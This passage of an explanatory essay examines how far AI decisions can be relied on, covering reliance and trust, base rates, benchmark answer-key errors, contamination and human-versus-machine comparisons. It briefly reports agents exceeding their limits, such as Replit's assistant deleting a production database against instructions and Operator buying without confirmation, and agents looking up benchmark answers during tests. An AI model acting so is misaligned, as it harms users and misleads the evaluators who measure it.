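# Can AI be trusted to find correct solutions, and how should the reliability of automated decisions be assessed?

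## What does it mean to rely on an AI system's answer?

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make or recommend decisions that people would otherwise make by judgement. Radiologists use such systems to read X-rays, American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies use them to look for overpaid benefits. The simplest systems are checklists and decision trees that people write by hand. Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to the more complex ones, most of which depend on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples instead of following written rules. Since the early 2020s, the same methods have produced programs that answer questions in ordinary language, write code and work on mathematical proofs.

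To rely on an AI system's answer is to act as if it were right. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) adopts the philosopher Goldberg's definition, in which relying on something to do a job means acting on the supposition that it will do that job. This does not require believing that it will. A doctor who orders a biopsy because a program marked a scan as suspicious has relied on the program, even if she privately doubts it. A clerk can rely on a spreadsheet formula without knowing that it is there.

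### Three kinds of system

A predictive scoring program turns a fixed set of facts about a case into a number or a label. It can estimate the probability of re-arrest from a defendant's age and record, or the probability of cancer from a mammogram. Developers fit the program to past cases with known outcomes, and whoever uses it picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. This is the easiest kind of system to test, at least in principle, because the range of possible answers is small and fixed beforehand.

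A language model produces text, so its answer can be anything text can express, such as a diagnosis with reasons, a legal argument or a computer program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes how developers train such a model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Developers then refine it by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Some rewards follow human preferences, while others, common in mathematics and coding, depend on whether the answer passes a check. The difference matters to anyone relying on an answer, because people can prefer a wrong one that reads well. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The report illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground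 and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and explained, line by line, why that fitted. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before correctly settling on a coffee bean. Both responses are adapted from real ones, and the report does not name the models.

An AI agent is a model of this general kind with tools, such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer, and software that lets it plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. Its answer is often an action, such as making a purchase, editing a file or cancelling a subscription. Errors can also arise from the way the parts work together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician carries it out, so the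 repair is wrong even though no single component appears to have failed.

### Reliance and trust

Many philosophers distinguish relying on something from trusting it, though everyday speech treats the two as much the same. In two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a person relies on a chair to hold and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold. It would be odd to speak of trusting either.

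In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier gave the best-known account of the difference between trust and mere reliance. She held that to trust people is to rely on their good will, whereas mere reliance can rest on their habits, fear or self-interest. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. A shopper can rely on a grocer's wish for profit to keep the food safe, and can also trust the grocer to care whether customers come to harm. Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Later writers often mention only betrayal, as *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out, and so leave out milder cases, such as a friend who lets you down by forgetting an errand but does not betray you.

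If trust requires good will, it cannot apply to AI systems. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, drew that conclusion for medicine: a program has no good will towards patients and no motive to act in their interests, so doctors and patients can only rely on it. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, replied that this argument assumes from the start that trust holds only between humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry lists several problems with the good-will account even between humans. For example, people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will, and a confidence trickster counts on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. In his later paper, Ferrario proposes to treat trust as a property of reliance that measures its efficiency. Roughly, a user who rightly relies on a system and spends little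 effort monitoring it has a high level of trust in it.

This is largely a dispute about what the word "trust" should cover. Both camps accept that people rely on AI systems, and either can ask whether that reliance has good grounds. Baier's distinction is still useful because it shows where those grounds have to come from. A colleague's good will provides some of them, since she is likely to speak up if an instruction would plainly hurt the patient. For a program's answer, they have to come from its record of performance and from the people who built it and chose to use it. Those people can let a patient or a claimant down in Baier's sense, even if the program cannot.

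### Capability and reliability

A good record can show a system's capability, which is what it can do at least some of the time, or its reliability, which is how dependably it does its intended task under stated conditions and over repeated use.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual way of testing agents, which reports the average success rate and little else, because that average doesn't show whether an agent fails predictably. An agent that completes 80% of the tasks in a test might always succeed on four-fifths of them and always fail on the rest, in which case a user can learn which tasks to do herself. But it might instead fail at random, one time in five, on every task. If she then gives it the same task five times, the chance that all five runs succeed is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%.

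In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents that operate a desktop or browser several times on the same tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. An agent that succeeded once could fail on the next attempt, even though neither the model nor the task had changed. This was partly because some tasks were ambiguous, so different runs could interpret them differently. To address this ambiguity, the researchers suggest letting the agent ask the user what they meant.

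Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had risen markedly but reliability only a little. They used two benchmarks and twelve metrics designed to be independent of average accuracy. Models from all the leading companies performed similarly, so one careless developer does not explain the result. Agents released since then may have narrowed the gap, but a higher accuracy score would not establish that they had. The same paper describes two incidents reported in 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both cases the developer had judged the system capable beforehand.

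The gap can also run the other way. A pocket calculator does very little, and does it every time.

### The three parts of a reliability claim

Reliability engineering estimates how dependably machinery will keep working. Pan and colleagues, who apply its methods to AI, hold that a claim of reliability has meaning only if it specifies what counts as a failure, the operating conditions under which the claim holds, and the evidence that supports it. A hospital that wants help with referrals would learn little about any of these from the claim "This model answers 92% of medical exam questions correctly." A usable claim would be closer to this invented example: "The current version of the software sends no more than 2 in 100 urgent cases to the routine queue when it processes English-language referral letters for adults, according to a check of last year's letters."

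An AI system can fail even when its answer is right. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as failures, whatever the final result. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning that led to it was invalid, and count it as a success if a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. The rule about passing cases on needs a limit, since a system that did so every time would never fail. Whether invalid reasoning should count as failure depends on the task. An agency that refuses a benefit owes the claimant sound reasons, while a mathematician who has verified a proof line by line need not care how the program arrived at it. They also warn that a written chain of thought may be a justification composed after the fact, so one that looks sound may not show how the system reached its answer.

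Operating conditions cover the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools the system calls and the changes or attacks that its operators should expect. When someone changes the prompt, the model or a tool, Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again, because results from the old configuration may no longer apply. Retesting is a heavy demand on an organisation that rents a model from a company that updates it every few months, but without it, claims about the system actually in use seem hard to support.

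Assessing reliability also requires knowing how often a system fails. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the government with non-existent references and a fabricated court quotation. These cases prove that such failures happen, but they don't let us calculate a failure rate because the number of correct answers is missing. Pan and colleagues show how much the rate can matter, using records from four companies that tested self-driving cars on Californian public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The records contain 479 occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, and ranking the companies by the number of these events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

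### Degrees of deferral

The amount of evidence a user needs depends partly on how much of the decision she still makes herself. She defers to a system when she acts on its answer without deciding the case afresh. Engineers have used scales to grade deferral for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank designed for operating undersea equipment remotely.

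People usually rely on an AI system's answers in one of four ways. The system may only advise, as when a radiologist reads a scan, looks at the program's marks and decides for herself. It may propose an answer that a person has to approve before it takes effect. A person may audit a sample of answers after they have taken effect. Or the system may act alone, and people learn of its errors through complaints and accidents.

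*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, divides a similar range for agents into five levels according to the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver comes in only when the agent gets stuck or reaches a risky step, so the agent does most things without anyone's approval. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

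*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to keep users from drifting into meaningless approvals as an open problem at the approver level. The problem also arises with AI systems that aren't agents. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day without opening the files has deferred as completely as one who lets the system act alone, although the paperwork records 300 human decisions. The formal arrangement therefore shows only the minimum amount of deferral. Whether a given degree of deferral is justified depends on the stakes as well as the error rate.

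### False alarms, misses and base rates

A yes-or-no answer can be wrong in two ways. A false positive reports something that isn't there, and a false negative misses something that is. In medical testing, the corresponding success rates are called sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. If 10,000 people take a test that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and 100 of them have the disease, the test will on average flag 90 people who are ill and 990 who are healthy.

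| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Test clears | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

It is tempting to read the 90% as the chance that a flagged person is ill. The actual figure is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. The reason is the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases examined. Here it is 1%, and a 10% error rate among 9,900 healthy people produces eleven times as many alarms as a 90% success rate among 100 ill ones. An all-clear from the same test, on the other hand, is right 99.9% of the time. In general:

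share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same test produces 4,500 true alarms and 500 false ones among 10,000 patients, so 90% of its alarms are right. Any reliability claim should therefore include the base rate among its operating conditions. A hospital that buys the test because of the clinic's results and then uses it to screen the general public will find that most of its alarms are false. Raising the specificity to 99% helps, but at a base rate of 1% the test still produces 99 false alarms for every 90 true ones.

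How much people defer to the system determines who bears these errors. If a doctor has to approve each alarm, she opens 1,080 files to find 90 patients, or twelve files for each patient she finds. If the system acts alone, 990 healthy people are called in for treatment they do not need. An auditor who draws 100 of the 10,000 cases at random will probably see several false alarms, but has only about one chance in ten of finding any of the ten missed patients. An auditor who draws only from the flagged cases cannot find any of them, because the system did not flag them.

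## How is it settled whether an answer was correct?

To count right and wrong answers, a tester needs a reference standard, which is whatever is used to decide whether an answer was correct. The example of the 10,000 patients relied on someone knowing which 100 were ill. In a real test, that knowledge comes from a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a doctor's opinion, any of which can be wrong. Standards are strongest when marking an answer takes almost no judgement, and weakest for questions on which well-informed people still disagree.

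### Mechanical checks

A computer can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, and proof-checking software can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. For language models, the most familiar mechanical check is a software test. SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Each task comes from a resolved problem report in one of 12 public programming projects and the repair a human programmer made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and writes its own repair without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests of unrelated functions still do.

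Passing such a check shows only that the answer met the conditions the check covers. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building checks for agents, examined τ²-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the airline's database. An agent that correctly turns down a refund leaves the database in the same state as one that does nothing, so the check gives both the same result. Results can also depend on the machine running the check. On Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, the reference solution failed its own tests in 22 of 66 tasks when the researchers ran it on their setup.

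A code fix can also pass every test and still be poor work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a finding by Whitfill and colleagues (2026) that project maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed.

### Later outcomes

Many decisions cannot be checked immediately but can be checked later against what happened. For example, a patient who was given the all-clear either develops cancer within two years or does not, and a borrower either repays or defaults. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the decision.

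Checking answers against later outcomes is slow, and the developer may have replaced the model before the outcomes arrive. The decision can also change the outcome. If a program warns of an infection and the nurses treat it in time, the warning looks like a false alarm. Some outcomes can't be observed at all. If a defendant is jailed until trial, no one can learn whether he would have missed his court date. The recorded outcome may also be a proxy, as re-arrest is for reoffending.

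A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of cancer at 3% and orders a biopsy, which finds nothing. If her estimate is right, about 97 of 100 such biopsies will find nothing, so this result doesn't make her wrong. Her decision should be judged on what she could know at the time, because the outcome also depends on things nobody could know. Luck evens out over many cases, so if about 3 in 100 of the patients she puts at 3% turn out to have cancer, her estimates are sound.

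Whether a 3% risk justifies a biopsy depends on what each kind of error costs. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and correct decisions cost nothing, she should order one whenever

chance of cancer > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

Plain accuracy counts every error the same, regardless of how much harm it causes. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 referral letters are urgent, and missing one of them does as much harm as 50 false alarms.

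| | Urgent letters missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 20 | 10 | 97% | 1,010 |
| Program B | 5 | 95 | 90% | 345 |
| Treating every letter as routine | 50 | 0 | 95% | 2,500 |

Program B is the least accurate of the three, behind even a rule that never finds an urgent case. But it is clearly the best if one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, and it beats program A once a miss counts as much as about six. The hospital has to choose the figure of 50 because it can't be derived from data, and a patient might choose a different figure than a finance director would.

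### Agreement among experts

When an answer can't be checked mechanically and the outcome will be known too late, testers ask experts to judge it. Their verdict is good evidence of the truth only to the extent that experts working separately would reach the same one, and often they don't.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. At one insurance company, underwriters independently set premiums for identical cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, equivalent to one premium of $9,500 and another of $16,700. Nobody had noticed because a customer normally gets only one quote. One person's judgements of the same case can also vary. The book cites software developers who estimated the same task on two occasions and whose estimates differed by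 71% on average.

Reviewers of AI research also disagree. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked 29 specialists to classify papers that introduced benchmarks, and had 46 of the papers reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time.

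Some arithmetic shows what this does to an accuracy score. Imagine two equally good doctors who agree on 76% of yes-or-no cases and whose mistakes are independent. If each is right with probability *r*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² = 0.76, which gives *r* ≈ 0.86.

A program that is right a fraction *a* of the time, with mistakes independent of the doctor's, would then get this score when one of the doctors marks it:

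measured accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

A perfect program would score only 86%. One exactly as good as the doctors would score 76%, so the real gap of 14 points between them would appear as 10 in the scores. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the program could only reach it by making some of the same mistakes as the doctor. That can easily happen if it learned from her past readings.

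A majority vote of three such doctors would be right about 95% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. If all three learned the same outdated rule, voting will not remove the error.

Experts can also agree about an answer's flaws and still be unsure whether it passes. The Scientific American article *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade AI proofs of ten research-level problems. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs were borderline, so the best model's score was "six or seven".

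### Questions without a single right answer

People who know all the facts and make no mistakes can still disagree about whether a joke is offensive or how long a burglar should spend in prison. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and found that 47.8% of those that defined what they measured used a contested definition, for example of "harmlessness".

When raters disagree, a tester can take a majority vote and use the result as the answer key. But if 60 of 100 raters find a comment harmful and 40 do not, a program that labels it harmless has differed from the majority without getting a fact wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of ratings and describing the raters, since another group might have voted the other way.

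A tester can at least establish whether a program got the facts of the case right and stayed within the rules. The tester can also measure noise, meaning how much the answers to similar cases differ, without knowing the right answer. If two burglars with the same record get very different sentences, they have grounds for complaint, even if each sentence would be defensible by itself.

### Errors in answer keys

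A benchmark's reference standard is an answer key or a set of tests. Audits have found serious mistakes in several answer keys and test sets that developers relied on.

τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, has 50 airline tasks in which an agent must follow a policy document while it deals with a simulated customer. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. (That *Veritas* also counted 24 tasks is a coincidence.) Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own check, which found 25. They searched for tasks that almost every agent failed, and on which better agents did relatively worse. Language models then read the full record of each attempt, without seeing the mark, and judged whether it should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

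Removing the flawed tasks raised the average chance of succeeding at a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents, including ones built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures imply that agents passed a flawed task five times in a row less than 2% of the time. Removing tasks that agents fail always raises the average, so discarding a sound but very hard task by mistake would also have inflated their scores. The two teams' similar findings make many such mistakes unlikely. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents' stated confidence matched their results better on the 26 clean tasks. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is sure of a correct answer.

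SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair a faulty benchmark, SWE-bench. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

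The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks in the audit, but that is still about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but did not publish corrected scores.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later the same year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspect task, and 249 were identified as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, but again gave no corrected scores. The best pass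 rate had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, just 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs.

Checking answers mechanically against a key is only as reliable as the key. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, a program compares the model's answer, often a whole number, with the one on file. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share was higher after human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

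Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it. The figures come from different secondary sources, so they may not be strictly comparable. They are at least plausible, because 35% of the original 50 problems is about 18, and adding all 12 corrected problems would give 30 of the remaining 43, or 70%. The post also reports that the ranking of models hardly changed. Errors that affect all models alike can leave a benchmark usable for choosing between them, but are a bigger problem for reliability claims, which depend on the actual share of correct answers.

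The audits of τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified both started from tasks that models failed, which is a good way to find answer keys that reject correct answers but a poor way to find ones that accept wrong answers.

### Does a test measure what its name claims?

A test with a perfect answer key can still measure something other than what its title suggests. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test's scores support claims about the ability it is meant to measure.

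Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its makers present as a test of reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want a clearer argument for treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

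Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of their validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't show whether those are better or worse.

Researchers can examine validity by comparing tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychology. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the models that do best at mathematics also do best at everything else, and by similar amounts, researchers cannot tell from the scores whether the mathematics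 tests measure mathematics in particular.

Another way is to examine parts of the job that the score doesn't measure. In 13 of the sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored roughly the same on succeeding in five out of five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into a violation, such as an improper refund.

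### Leaked questions

Leakage, or contamination, happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well from memory. The risk is greatest for benchmarks built from public sources, because developers train on much of the same text.

To test whether models had already seen the tasks or solutions in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over as many as 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the solutions, so another model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details that they could hardly have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview recited parts of a task and its fix from only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a detail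 from a later version of the software. The tests required that detail, but the task description did not include it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, which would give OpenAI a reason to abandon it. Still, the quoted passages are hard to explain without leakage, and one of the models was OpenAI's own.

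Scores can also rise without memorised answers. Bean and colleagues note that developers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark select methods that happen to suit it. On GSM8K, models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind. Agents with web access can look up the answers during the test, and Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which they did.

Keeping the questions private helps, but some people still have access to them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of the problems, had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer benchmark of 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ends earlier cannot have learned a solution. For later models, Epoch AI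 can leave out any problem solved before the model's training data ended, so the usable set will shrink as solutions appear.

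## Do AI systems decide as well as people on the same cases?

If a program gets 80% of its diagnoses right, a hospital still needs to know how many its own doctors would have got right. A tester can score both against an answer key or later outcomes, but the scores are comparable only if the program and the doctors took the same test.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison tests people and AI systems on the same cases. Suppose a specialist gets 98% of easy scans and 80% of hard ones right, while a program gets 95% and 60% right. The specialist is better at both. But if nine in ten of her scans are hard and nine in ten of the program's are easy, she scores 82% overall and the program scores 92%.

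The AI system and the people also need the same information. A program that reads a complete hospital record may find the diagnosis in a note that a specialist wrote a week after the doctor made a decision. But doctors normally see the patient, so a test that gives them only a written summary measures how well they reason from summaries. Researchers therefore have to choose between giving both sides the same information, which compares their reasoning, and giving each side the information it would have in practice, which compares the options open to a hospital.

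Studies that compare AI with people should report how skilled the people are and let them use their usual tools. The claim that an AI is "better than doctors" means little unless it is clear whether the doctors were trainees or specialists in the disease, and whether they could look things up as they would at work.

Finally, the markers shouldn't know which answers came from the program. Hiding the names is rarely enough, because a language model's answers often differ from a busy doctor's in length and layout. A careful tester puts all the answers into one format and then checks whether the markers can still guess which are the program's.

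### Statistical formulas against expert judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected early comparisons of experts and formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Each study used facts about a person, such as test scores or a criminal record, to predict a later outcome, such as success in training or a return to prison. The expert weighed the facts in her head, while the formula combined them in a fixed way. In nearly all of the about 20 studies Meehl found, the formula predicted at least as well as the expert.

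Robyn Dawes, also a psychologist, showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formula need not even be a good one. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

In a proper model, statisticians choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes called a model improper if its weights were chosen any other way. In one of his examples, people predicted the first-year grades of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. The correlation between their predictions and the real grades averaged 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A model that put the ten facts on a common scale and weighted them equally reached 0.60. Proper weights reached 0.57 when tested on students whose data had not been used to choose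 them, and even random weights with the correct plus or minus sign averaged 0.51.

Equal weights work because useful facts about a person tend to support the same conclusion, so moderate changes to the weights barely alter who ranks highest. Weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance patterns in that sample. People choose sensible facts but combine them differently from one case to the next. Kahneman and his co-authors found this inconsistency, or noise, among insurance underwriters, and a formula avoids it by combining the facts the same way every time.

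*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies comparing experts with formulas in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% (8 studies) to 16%. In many of the rest, the two performed about equally, so formulas usually matched experts and often beat them. The experts' training and experience made little difference to the result. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the view that meeting people gives them an advantage.

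Critics object that many of these studies put the experts at a disadvantage. The judges in Dawes's grades example were themselves students. Others worked from files when they would normally have met the person, or predicted outcomes they never had to predict at work and so had never learned from. These objections have some force against individual studies, but they explain less well why experts so rarely did better across 136 comparisons with different tasks and judges.

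Meehl himself raised another objection, that formulas miss facts nobody thought to include. A formula may predict that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't. In most of the few studies in which experts did better than the formula, they had information it lacked. But people see such exceptions too often. An expert who overrides the formula whenever a case feels special will introduce more errors than she corrects, unless her exceptions are as clear-cut as a broken leg.

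A formula also needs a list of relevant facts and past cases with known outcomes, so these results apply to repeated predictions, such as those about parole or relapse. They may not hold for language models, because much of the formulas' advantage came from giving identical cases identical answers, and a language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice.

### The bail study

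After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning program trained on several hundred thousand cases from 2008 to 2013. The program combined many small decision trees to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss a court date, using the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The judges had the same information, and they also saw the defendant and heard the lawyers.

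The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. In a simulation in which the program made all the decisions, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

The main difficulty is that outcomes are known only for defendants whom a judge released. When the program would have released a man whom the judge had jailed, the simulation used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records in place of his. This could make the program look better than it is. For example, the judge may have jailed him for threatening a witness in the courtroom, which the program's data do not include.

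Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less by chance. In an invented example, lenient and strict judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 135 miss a court date, and the strict judges release 800, of whom 110 do. The program then "jails" the 100 people it ranks riskiest among the 900 whom the lenient judges released. If 50 of those 100 missed court, 800 released people remain, of whom 85 missed court, compared with 110 for the strict judges. Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the program only jails people whom a judge had released. In the real data, the program also did better than the stricter judges.

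For the same reason, the method cannot test a program that frees people whom even lenient judges jail, so the 41.9% still depends on the assumption. The program may also have been given a narrower aim than the judges had. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, but a judge might reasonably worry more about violence, or about a defendant who would lose his job in jail. The researchers found that violent crime could fall as well, which addresses the worry about violence but not the one about jobs. The study provides strong evidence that judges misjudge risk, but it compares decisions only on paper, and the program was never used in court.

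### A randomised trial of breast-cancer screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided the problem of missing outcomes by randomly assigning women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways and then following both groups. It assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

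The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (95% confidence interval 1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
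| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's organisers had decided beforehand to accept the new method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The result therefore supports the claim that the new method is not much worse, but doesn't show that it is better, because a ratio of 1, which would mean equal rates, is well within the interval.

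The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it arose mainly because radiologists using the program found many more cancers at screening, and much less because fewer came to light later. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, and combining these with the sensitivities gives roughly 338 and 262 cancers found at screening. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman. Others may have been found early enough to help her, with a benefit that takes longer than two years to show. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers with AI support (75 against 89) and fewer of the larger ones (38 against 48). These counts are encouraging, but they are presented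 only as a description.

The trial compared two radiologists with radiologists working with software, and the second arrangement did at least about as well with less reading. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) had earlier reported 44% fewer readings in the same trial. Radiologists stayed involved throughout, and no woman got an all-clear from the program alone, so the trial doesn't show how the program would do by itself. As a test of a whole way of working, though, with ordinary patients and a later outcome, it is the best of the medical comparisons discussed here.

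### Second opinions in an emergency room

Researchers from Harvard and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested three OpenAI models on written cases and on the records of real patients. They published the results in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), by which time all three models were old. Reports of the study often confuse the models. The emergency-room experiment used o1, released in December 2024, and the older GPT-4o. The other five experiments used written cases and tested o1-preview, an early version of o1 from September 2024.

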